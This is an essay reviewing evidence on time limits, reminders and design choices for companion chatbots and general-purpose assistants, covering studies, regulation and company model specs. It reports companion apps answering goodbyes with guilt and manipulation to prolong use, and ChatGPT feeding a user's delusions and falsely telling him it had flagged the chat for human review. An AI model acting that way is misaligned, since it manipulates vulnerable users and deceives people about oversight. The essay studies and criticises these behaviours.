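OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people see its reminders, how many select "Keep chatting", or whether anyone uses ChatGPT less as a result. Character.AI does not appear to have published how teenagers' total time on its platform changed, how many moved to other products, or how they felt. Regulators in New York, California and China also do not seem to have released figures on use or distress since their rules took effect.

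From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report time spent, return visits or signs of dependence. Adam's Law may be more informative because it requires independent audits, the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. Auditors must describe the protections companies adopted and how they tested whether those protections work, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

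So far the evidence is anecdotes and complaints. Sherwood News reported that teenagers were upset about losing Character.AI's chatbots. Some of the users whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied thought that restrictions aimed at sexual content also took away comfort and creative play, though they did not object to safeguards as such.

Some users move elsewhere. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, includes a category for posts about other platforms and tools that users built to help each other migrate. These tools suggest that moving a character takes effort and that enough people want to do it for someone to write the software. They can't show what share of users left after the ban on minors, or whether those who moved spent more time on the new service than the old one.

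Character.AI's ban could provide much better evidence, because it treated people of nearly the same age differently. A user who turned 18 in early November 2025 kept open-ended chat, while one who turned 18 in late December lost it for about a month. Researchers with phone records could compare the two groups' total chatbot use, sleep and contact with friends. False ages would make the comparison less accurate, but the phone records could also show how many minors kept access.

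Some usage limits are commercial. 404 Media reported that Character.AI had increased its restrictions on free use, and described users as almost uniformly upset. A limit for people who don't pay gives the most attached users the strongest reason to start paying, and it may reduce a company's costs without making anyone less dependent.

### Limits on phones and games

Researchers have tested usage limits more rigorously on other technologies. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They gave a randomly chosen group an app that let people set optional daily time limits for other apps, starting the next day. Some could postpone a limit once they reached it, usually after a wait.

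Over 12 weeks, having access to this tool reduced use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. That implies a fall from roughly 137 minutes to 115. People with the tool also reported fewer signs of addictive phone use. If a similar tool worked equally well on Character.AI, the average of 80 minutes a day would fall to about 67. That would be a modest change, and nobody has tested whether social media results apply to a chatbot character that users feel they know.

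In the same experiment, the researchers paid another randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group during those weeks, and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. Like the two-week break from ChatGPT, this restraint produced no rebound.

An imposed limit had very different results. In November 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, and three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the restriction, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week. The researchers had decided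 beforehand to treat only a change by a factor of two as meaningful, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed.

The gaming study can't show that the rule failed with children, because the data did not identify players' ages. If minors held one in ten of the heavy accounts and the rule stopped half of them, heavy play would fall by only 5%. A general rise in gaming over the same months could easily hide that drop. The study also covers only one part of the industry, and it predates China's much tighter rule of 2021, which allows minors one hour of play a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Still, the study gives regulators good reason to check whether a mandate has worked.

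Self-chosen and imposed limits could have different effects even at the same number of minutes. Someone who limits her own Instagram use has usually noticed something she regrets, and she can set the limit where it helps and leave YouTube unrestricted. A 14-year-old with a legal cap may see nothing wrong with his use and borrow his brother's account. Legal caps also set the same limit for everyone, including people for whom the chatbot was doing no harm.

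Voluntary limits have the opposite weakness, because they reach only people who want them. Allcott and colleagues found that participants tended to underestimate their future use of the apps, and people who don't expect a problem have little reason to guard against it. Someone who depends on a companion may also refuse a limit because losing time with the companion would hurt. Adam's Law takes a middle course by letting parents adjust the caps, but a child whose parents never link an account keeps the defaults.

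ChatGPT's reminder has neither advantage. The user did not ask for it, and it does not stop her from continuing.

### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

A limit that ends a relationship can cause the distress it was meant to prevent. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people on five Reddit forums described the end of a bond with a chatbot. They counted a bond as ended if a company altered or removed the companion, the user left, or something like a lost phone prevented contact.

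The researchers report more than 80,000 posts about such endings, which is probably an overestimate. That figure comes from a language model that flagged posts generously so that few would be missed. Two of the researchers read 500 randomly chosen posts and found that 10% concerned endings, which would be about 31,000 of the 307,717 posts in the collection. In the same sample, 27 of the 68 posts the model flagged were false alarms. The detailed findings rest on about 800 posts that the researchers examined by hand.

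People who gave a companion a personal name and spoke of it as a partner or relative tended to describe heartbreak, while those who treated it as a tool were mostly annoyed. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users called their companions "lobotomized". After the Soulmate app closed later that year, users held digital funerals.

Changes to general-purpose assistants can cause similar grief. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and users who described the old model as a companion or a substitute therapist found its successors cold. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about the loss of a model within a continuing service than about the closure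 of a companion app.

People's beliefs about the loss seem to have affected how they coped. Those who thought their companion was intact but trapped behind a safety filter kept trying to rescue it. They loaded old conversations into new chats, asked for ways around the filter, or tried to rebuild the character elsewhere. One user described the companion "dying" again after each attempt and felt unable to stop. Those who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Personality and the depth of the bond may explain some of this difference, since people who can't bear a loss may be the ones who refuse to see it as final.

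That finding is relevant when companies give in to pressure and restore a model they had withdrawn. Doing so relieves the people who miss it, but it also shows everyone that a loss may be temporary. Users waiting for the next reversal have less reason to accept that the relationship is over.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder to leave even an ordinary conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular apps and found that five responded manipulatively to farewells. Around 40% of the 1,200 goodbyes they examined drew a reply that used guilt, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

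The researchers then ran experiments in which American adults chatted with a companion and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. The most effective manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measured only time spent in the app would have counted the tactic as a success, even though it also made participants more inclined to stop using the app.

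There is a strong case for removing such messages even without evidence on dependence, because users would lose no comfort they value. The audit found no such manipulation in the sixth app, a wellness product, so a companion app can evidently do without it.

Time caps could be particularly unpleasant when combined with this tactic. If Theo pleads with a user to stay as her hour runs out, she feels guilty for leaving even though she can't stay. For minors, Adam's Law both caps sessions and requires measures against chatbots that discourage breaks. China bars emotional manipulation that pushes users of any age towards decisions against their own interests, but whether that covers a plea to keep chatting will depend on how regulators apply the rule.

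### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

New York's notices are meant to keep users from becoming attached to chatbots. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state lawmaker Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to react as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts this process. That is plausible for someone absorbed in a long role-play, but the notice has to arrive while the attachment is developing, and most sessions end long before the three-hour mark.

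Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that such reminders could do harm. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it isn't human. For someone who has nobody else to talk to, a reminder of this may only deepen the loneliness that led to the conversation. A married man quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues felt broken after uninstalling an app in which a knight protected his character, even though he knew the knight was "just lines of code".

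A reminder that no human is listening might even encourage people to confide by easing their fear of judgment. In the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, that fear was one of the main reasons people wanted to talk to an AI instead of a stranger. The effect on confiding is speculative, as is the claim that reminders deepen loneliness. No published trial seems to have tested the required notices on people who rely on a companion.

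Such a trial would be cheap, and it should separate two messages that SB 243 combines. One group could see a suggestion to take a break, a second a statement that the chatbot isn't human, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the harm comes from telling users that their confidant isn't a person, the suggestion to take a break should be safe by itself. Researchers would have to analyse isolated users separately, because a small average benefit could hide harm to them.

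### Whether gradual endings hurt less

People who favour limits can reply that the grief comes from how companies end these relationships. Users typically find their companion suddenly changed, or read a standard notice that the service is closing. An ending that people knew about from the start, or had several weeks to prepare for, might hurt much less.

The best support for this comes from people who ended the relationship themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that these users asked for less help, made fewer attempts to recover the companion and wrote about the ending as something finished. One person agreed on rules with a second, non-romantic AI assistant, including no last message and no replacement character, and credited their recovery to not facing it alone. Another, who said their companion had given them the confidence to come out as transgender, left it to live more fully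 offline.

However, people who choose to leave are often ready to. They may have made friends or become frightened by how much they were using the app. Either could explain why they coped better than people who lost a companion against their will. Choosing the ending also doesn't prevent pain, as the man who missed his knight shows. If people cope better because they control the ending, one that a company schedules may not provide the same benefit, however kindly it is worded.

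Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose designs that try to preserve some control. In their prototypes, the companion is a cloud, so that users expect it to disperse one day. After a user has, for example, contacted a friend despite feeling anxious, the app invites them to consider ending the relationship with the companion. It then reviews what they have practised and how they have used it with other people. The prototypes are meant to start discussion among designers, and there is no evidence yet that users would grieve less for a cloud than for Theo.

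Character.AI's treatment of minors is the closest thing to a gradual ending on a large scale. Teenagers had 27 days' notice and a daily allowance that was due to shrink. Some users still described the ban as "absolute hell", so notice evidently doesn't prevent distress for everyone. The company reduced only their hours, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that no major platform has designed a deliberate farewell. Without a comparison group that lost access overnight, nobody can tell whether the four weeks made things better or worse.

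Advance notice also gives people time to avoid ending the relationship. One user wrote that a companion had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", a different companion app. A month's warning may help some people say goodbye, but others may use it to move the relationship to a product with no limits.

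## Whether the findings carry over to general-purpose assistants, and what limits cost

Therapy chatbots such as ED ESSI have a single purpose that users know when they open them, whereas ChatGPT and Claude can do almost any task and few people open them for treatment. The trials of single-session therapy chatbots didn't measure dependence, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Applying their results to general-purpose assistants adds more uncertainty, and how much depends on who the users are, what they want and how the products work.

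### Users, purposes, memory and rival products

Everyone in the megastudy had at least moderate depression, and everyone in the ED ESSI trial was waiting for treatment. An assistant's users are much more varied. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika. The two groups had mostly similar personalities, but the ChatGPT users were less depressed (an average score of 3.09, compared with 4.30 for Replika users) and had higher incomes.

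If an assistant's users are at lower risk than a companion app's, a limit prevents less dependence for each person it restricts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so a cap on all users would restrict about 666 people without such signs for each person with them. On a hypothetical companion app where one user in 20 showed such signs, the ratio would be 19 to one. This weakens the case for limiting everyone's use of an assistant.

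People also come to assistants for different reasons. Manoli and colleagues asked participants to rank 16 roles that their chatbot played, with 16 as the most important. ChatGPT averaged 14.2 as an assistant, 7.2 as a friend and 2.7 as a partner, while Replika averaged 13.0 as a friend. Someone who starts a session about worry has agreed to a subject and expects to stop, but a planned goodbye may seem arbitrary to someone who wants a formula fixed and has agreed to no such limits. The case for some kind of safeguard is also stronger for such users, because people who never sought emotional support haven't considered whether they want it from a chatbot. The role of adviser ranked fairly high for both products, and practical and personal matters mix most easily in advice.

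The biggest difference is that a therapy programme has one purpose, so its designers know where it should end. ED ESSI ends once it has covered its three topics. A general-purpose assistant has no such end point, and a designer who wants one must choose it arbitrarily, usually by setting a time limit.

People don't always stay on the subject, even with a single-purpose chatbot. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave people a chatbot exercise coach on WhatsApp for six weeks. Participants mostly discussed exercise, but some asked about diet and sleep, and one told the coach about a panic attack. Another insisted that the coach deserved a name, chose one and used it from then on. This will probably happen more with a general-purpose chatbot.

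Memory seems to matter less. A single-session programme has no earlier conversations to draw on, while a general-purpose assistant may retain what someone wrote about her divorce last spring. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had little effect on attachment over four weeks, so this difference only slightly weakens the comparison between the two.

Users of a therapy programme can also open another chatbot, and most of Amanda's participants had already used one. But switching is a bigger problem for an assistant with a cap. If the assistant closes while someone is halfway through a spreadsheet, they have an obvious reason to finish it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whereas someone who has completed a course has little reason to repeat it elsewhere that evening. Easy switching therefore weakens the case for caps far more than the case for an optional programme, which doesn't restrict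 what users can already do.

### Four designs for one conversation

Ruth keeps her family's bills in a spreadsheet. One evening she asks an assistant why the monthly total is too high, and after 56 minutes of checking formulas she finds that a phone contract appears twice. One entry is her mother's. Ruth types that her mother died three weeks ago and that she can't bring herself to delete the row.

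| Design | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A cap of one hour a day on all use | The chat closes four minutes later |
| A limit triggered by emotional content | A notice appears, and Ruth has ten more minutes |
| An optional structured session | The assistant offers a 15-minute exercise on getting through the next week, which ends with a summary and a goodbye |
| A less relationship-seeking manner | The assistant offers condolences, suggests moving the row to another sheet and asks whether Ruth has someone to talk to, with no time limit |

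The cap is the simplest to build. It needs no access to what Ruth writes, so there is no risk of misinterpreting her messages, and it would also limit overreliance on the assistant for answers. But it treats an hour spent on formulas the same as an hour spent talking about grief. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, a month of non-personal conversation barely changed whom people would confide in, so a cap on an assistant would mostly remove time that does little to make people turn to AI for comfort. The cap ends Ruth's conversation just as it becomes important to her, and the next day she can talk about her mother only if she spends less time on arithmetic.

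A limit triggered by emotional content doesn't interrupt the arithmetic, but it arrives just after someone has confided something, and Ruth could reasonably conclude that she shouldn't have mentioned her mother. A notice without a countdown would be gentler. Shi and colleagues propose that assistants warn users at sign-up that a conversation may shift from a task to emotional support, tell them when it has, and occasionally suggest that they share the same concern with a friend, relative or professional. No trial appears to have tested these notices.

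OpenAI already uses emotional content to decide which model replies. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. This may improve the answer Ruth gets, but she can still continue the conversation.

The optional session is closest to the programmes that researchers have tested, because Ruth agrees to a subject and knows when it will finish. People who don't want it can decline without penalty. However, the ordinary chat stays open after the session ends, so the session limits only one conversation, not overall use of the product. The people who most need an ending may also be the most likely to decline one. A good session could also make Ruth more willing to confide in AI, as the OpenAI–MIT trial suggests.

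A less relationship-seeking manner has the best direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's warmth and found that more warmth raised separation distress but made almost no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot. Because the less relationship-seeking manner applies to every conversation, no software has to recognise grief. The assistant can still offer Ruth condolences without claiming that it has lost someone too or that it will miss her when she logs off. But this design wouldn't stop her from talking all night, and separation distress rose somewhat even with the coldest chatbot in the study.

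A company could combine this plainer manner with an optional session, because neither makes the assistant less useful to people who want help with a spreadsheet.

### What a detector would get wrong

A limit triggered by emotional content depends on software that can recognise it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 conversations are emotional, which is close to the share Anthropic reported for Claude. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

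correct flags = 30 × 0.90 = 27

wrong flags = 970 × 0.05 ≈ 48

share of flags that are correct = 27 ÷ (27 + 48) = 36%

Nearly two-thirds of the people who see the notice would be having ordinary conversations, such as getting help with a condolence card for a colleague or a funeral scene for a novel. The detector wrongly flags only 5% of ordinary conversations, but these are so common that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. To make 90% of flags correct without missing more emotional conversations, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.3%.

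The problem gets much worse when the target is rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 300 in a million, show possible signs of heightened attachment. In a million messages, a detector with the same error rates would correctly flag 270 of these and wrongly flag almost 50,000 others, so about one flag in 186 would be right. To catch a useful share of the worrying conversations, OpenAI has to accept some false positives. It acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

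The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. The novelist loses nothing if a more careful model answers her, and a second or two if she has to dismiss a notice. If the system closes the chat, she may lose an evening's work.

Designers could reduce false alarms by waiting for a pattern. If a safeguard acted only when the same detector flagged at least three of a person's last ten conversations, someone with no emotional conversations would have about a 1% chance of triggering it by accident, while someone with emotional content in half of her conversations would have about a 93% chance. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, which they often won't be, since the novelist may write about funerals every night. Still, waiting for a pattern is better than reacting to Ruth's first sentence about her mother. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that regulators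 should look at how people's habits change over time instead of at single sessions.

### Why emotional use is a poor sign of dependence

Even a perfect detector of emotional conversations would mostly find people who aren't dependent. Someone who talks to an assistant once about their grief, for example, is using it in an ordinary way. The detector could also miss people who are dependent, such as a man who asks an assistant to approve every text message before he sends it but never writes anything emotional.

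An Anthropic study looked for conversations with Claude that could undermine people's own judgment. It similarly distinguished asking for direction on a minor decision from delegating every decision. The researchers graded vulnerability, attachment, and reliance and dependency separately, each from none to severe. A person in an acute crisis, for example, can be extremely vulnerable without any attachment to the chatbot.

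The signs of dependence were also much rarer than emotional conversations. According to The Decoder, the study found attachment in about one interaction in 1,200, and reliance and dependency in about one in 2,500. Anthropic's earlier figure for emotional conversations was 2.9%, or about one in 34. Even if every interaction with signs of dependency were also emotional, those interactions would make up only a small part of the emotional ones:

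(1 ÷ 2,500) ÷ 0.029 ≈ 0.014, or about one in 70

The two figures come from different samples and use different definitions, so the ratio is rough. Still, it would have to be off by a large factor for emotional content to be a good sign of dependence.

OpenAI's more careful definition of emotional reliance covers possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to what researchers mean by dependence and problematic use, but much of it happens outside the conversation, where a company can't see it.

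Companies can't rely on users' ratings to find the problem either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's study, reports that users gave higher approval to interactions with more potential to disempower them by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that adjusted its safeguards to please users could therefore weaken those safeguards where they were needed.

### Whether language models keep to a structure

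An optional session needs a language model that can follow a plan and then stop. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a single session of behavioural activation, a treatment in which people plan activities that might lift their mood. The chatbot's instructions set a goal for each of the session's seven phases, from introduction to closing. They also limited replies to 30 words and told the chatbot to politely decline unrelated requests. The researchers made it go through the phases in order because a version with more conversational freedom had followed the plan less closely in early tests.

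No patients took part. GPT-4o also played 48 depressed young people, and ten psychotherapists or advanced trainees rated the transcripts. The chatbot went through all seven phases every time. It averaged 4.03 on a 0-to-6 scale of fidelity to the treatment, where 3 counts as satisfactory for human therapists. Thirteen of the 14 components averaged above 3.

The chatbot was better at following the order of the session than at judging what people told it. For example, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea. It scored lowest, at 2.92, on explaining how rewards reinforce behaviour.

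Two sessions went badly even though the chatbot had marked every phase as complete. In one, the simulated user asked broad questions about motivation, stress and social skills. In the other, it kept asking what would happen if the suggestions didn't help. Both times, the chatbot answered each question without returning to the plan. Reaching the last phase therefore doesn't show that a chatbot properly carried out the earlier ones.

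Two failures in 48 may understate the problem, because the experts rated the simulated users' difficulty at only 1.23 out of 6. One expert pointed out that real patients often begin by saying they can't think of any activities. Ruth, who came for help with a spreadsheet and has just mentioned her mother, would be even harder to keep on course. But this version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and newer models may follow long instructions better.

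Kuhlmeier and colleagues suggest telling the chatbot to acknowledge a stray question briefly and then return to the plan. That would help someone who is drifting off topic. But a grieving person who asks what to do if the exercise doesn't help may have raised the most important question of the session, and a chatbot following a strict plan would move on too quickly.

### What limits cost their users

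Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, measured the effects of deliberately making a chatbot harder to use. Twenty-four people each wrote eight short paragraphs: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without help, and six with chatbots that each added a different obstacle. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its answer again every 15 seconds, and another replied only with questions.

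All six obstacles increased workload, frustration and the time people took. Writing a paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.6 minutes with the one that demanded long prompts. On average, people were slower with each of the six obstacles than without a chatbot.

In return for the effort, people felt that the writing was more their own, and most of the obstacles helped them remember it. The average recall score was 0.78 out of 1 with the chatbot that only asked questions, compared with 0.38 with the ordinary one. Obstacles like these might therefore reduce overreliance on assistants for answers. It is less clear what they would do for Ruth, who isn't trying to learn or write anything.

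Some participants found ways around the obstacles. One padded prompts with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back in to reach the word count. When the chatbot could reply with only one sentence, people sent an average of 6.0 messages per paragraph, up from 2.1. People might also respond to session caps by coming back more often. But the tasks were short and impersonal, and someone who is attached to a chatbot may respond differently.

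A hard stop would probably burden users more than any of these obstacles, because Chen and Gero's participants could always carry on. The researchers tried designs with a long lockout but dropped them before the study, partly because they might feel punitive. Even the 15-second limit made one participant think about how to cope with the lost text instead of about the paragraph. Someone who reached a daily cap halfway through a tax return would have to work out the next day where she had stopped.

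Designers could warn people before they reach the cap, save their work, or exempt practical tasks. But exempting tasks requires a detector, which would raise false alarms, and it gives people a reason to present their grief as a task, as Ruth could by asking for help with a eulogy.

People who have nobody else to ask may lose the most from limits on emotional use. Shi and colleagues note that friends and therapists may be asleep or busy when someone needs them. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, Replika users had lower incomes, less education and more depression than ChatGPT users, so a strict limit on companionship might most hurt people who would struggle to pay for a therapist. No trial seems to have followed such people after an assistant declined to continue.

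Reducing warmth could also make an assistant less effective as a coach. Li and colleagues built three versions of their exercise coach to test this. One avoided empathy, one used GPT-4o's default empathy, and one looked for signs of discouragement, such as users saying they could have done better, and responded as a health professional would. Each participant used every version for two separate weeks.

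The analysis covered 13 of the 33 people who started. These 13 struggled to tell the versions apart, and on average rated the one without empathy slightly more useful than the most empathetic one (4.06 against 3.87 out of 5), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their intention to follow the coach's advice and their confidence that they could grew faster with the most empathetic version than with the one without empathy (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047). Average step counts did not differ significantly.

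Of the 18 people who dropped out, half had last talked with the version without empathy and about a sixth with the most empathetic one. With so few people, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that empathy keeps people in a programme.

The study gives a weak reason to keep empathy in coaching and no reason to add simulated feelings. A designer can stop a chatbot from claiming that it has missed a user since Tuesday and still have it recognize when she is discouraged.

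### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's stated aims resemble the design with a plainer manner and no time limit. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside the company, describes a default personality that is warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds". It rules out a fictional past, romantic interests and a fear of death, on the grounds that they would invite unhealthy dependence. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about OpenAI's rules for its models, describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

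OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With under-18s, it must also avoid romantic role-play and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows how difficult this is in practice. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the sample reply, ChatGPT encourages human contact, explaining that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others. But it also says "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud" and ends with a question that invites another message, so the conversation has no natural place to stop.

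Anthropic says Claude is not designed for emotional support and connection, but recognises that people use it that way. In those conversations, it wants Claude to respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. More generally, it tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and "fostering excessive engagement".

A time cap is a fixed rule, whereas a warm but undemanding manner depends on the model's judgment in every reply. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes this trade-off in general terms. Clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make it harder to manipulate a model into breaking them, but they can fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. For example, a user who came for help with a spreadsheet might start talking about a dead parent.

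Anthropic's post on user wellbeing reports tests of Claude's sycophancy and of how it handles suicide and self-harm. Neither measures dependence, although Ibrahim and colleagues' trial suggests that a less agreeable chatbot may do less to make real-life company seem unsatisfying. OpenAI does publish scores for emotional reliance, which give the share of replies that follow its rules in deliberately difficult conversations.

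| OpenAI's test of emotional reliance | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Written conversations, October 2025 | 50% | 97% |
| Voice models, with invented prompts | 72% | 91% |
| Simulated extended conversations, August 2026 | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Conversations with under-18s, August 2026 | 93.7% | 92.1% |

The voice scores come from a separate OpenAI report, and the two from August 2026 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Each row uses a different test, so figures are comparable only within a row. Neither of the August declines was statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher than GPT-5.6 on emotional reliance among under-18s.

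An automated grader measured the rise from 50% to 97%. Clinicians compared the same updated model with a different baseline, the older GPT-4o, and found a more modest improvement of 42% fewer undesirable answers. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score near 100% therefore shows that replies match OpenAI's rules, which not every clinician would apply in the same way.

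Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health tests check only whether the model violated company policy. This seriously limits what the tests can show about dependence, because a model could follow the policy in every reply to someone who returns 30 times a day. To find out whether the policy prevents dependence, OpenAI would have to follow users over time, as it did with MIT.

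OpenAI has begun to carry some warnings from one chat into later ones, in what it calls safety summaries. OpenAI says these cover self-harm and harm to others, and that in everyday chats users showed no meaningful preference for replies with or without them. Emotional reliance also develops over many chats, so similar summaries might help a model recognise it. However, they would require a form of memory, and Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory in emotional conversations, so the cap would need an exception for such safeguards.

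### When safeguards weaken in very long chats

Long conversations can be risky even without attachment, because a chatbot's safeguards may work less well in them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things that need strengthening. One likely reason for the weakness is that a language model works from the text of the conversation so far, and after hundreds of messages its original instructions are a tiny part of that text.

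*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses an extreme case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. The transcripts contain more than a million words, or about 35,000 a day.

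When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and later sent general advice about the model's errors. Any limit that refers people to human help depends on someone suitable being there to answer.

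Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore have detected a problem from the text alone, and a false alarm would have been unlikely with so many messages flagged.

One case can't show that the length of the conversation caused the failure. ChatGPT may have been too agreeable from the start, and the million-word conversation may only have given it more chances to do harm. Brooks's main problem was delusion, not emotional dependence, so a limit that would have protected him might not help someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot but not delusional.

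OpenAI has since reported uneven progress. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time in simulated self-harm conversations, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

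A time cap would probably have interrupted Brooks. Just reading 35,000 words at 250 words a minute takes about two hours and 20 minutes, more than the two hours a day that Adam's Law will allow minors by default. But if accumulated text is what weakens the safeguards, a designer could use either of two less restrictive measures, both of which would let Ruth finish her spreadsheet. The first is to start a fresh chat after a certain length and carry over only what the task needs. The second is even simpler, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues used it to guard against drift by repeating some of their instructions at the end of the prompt.
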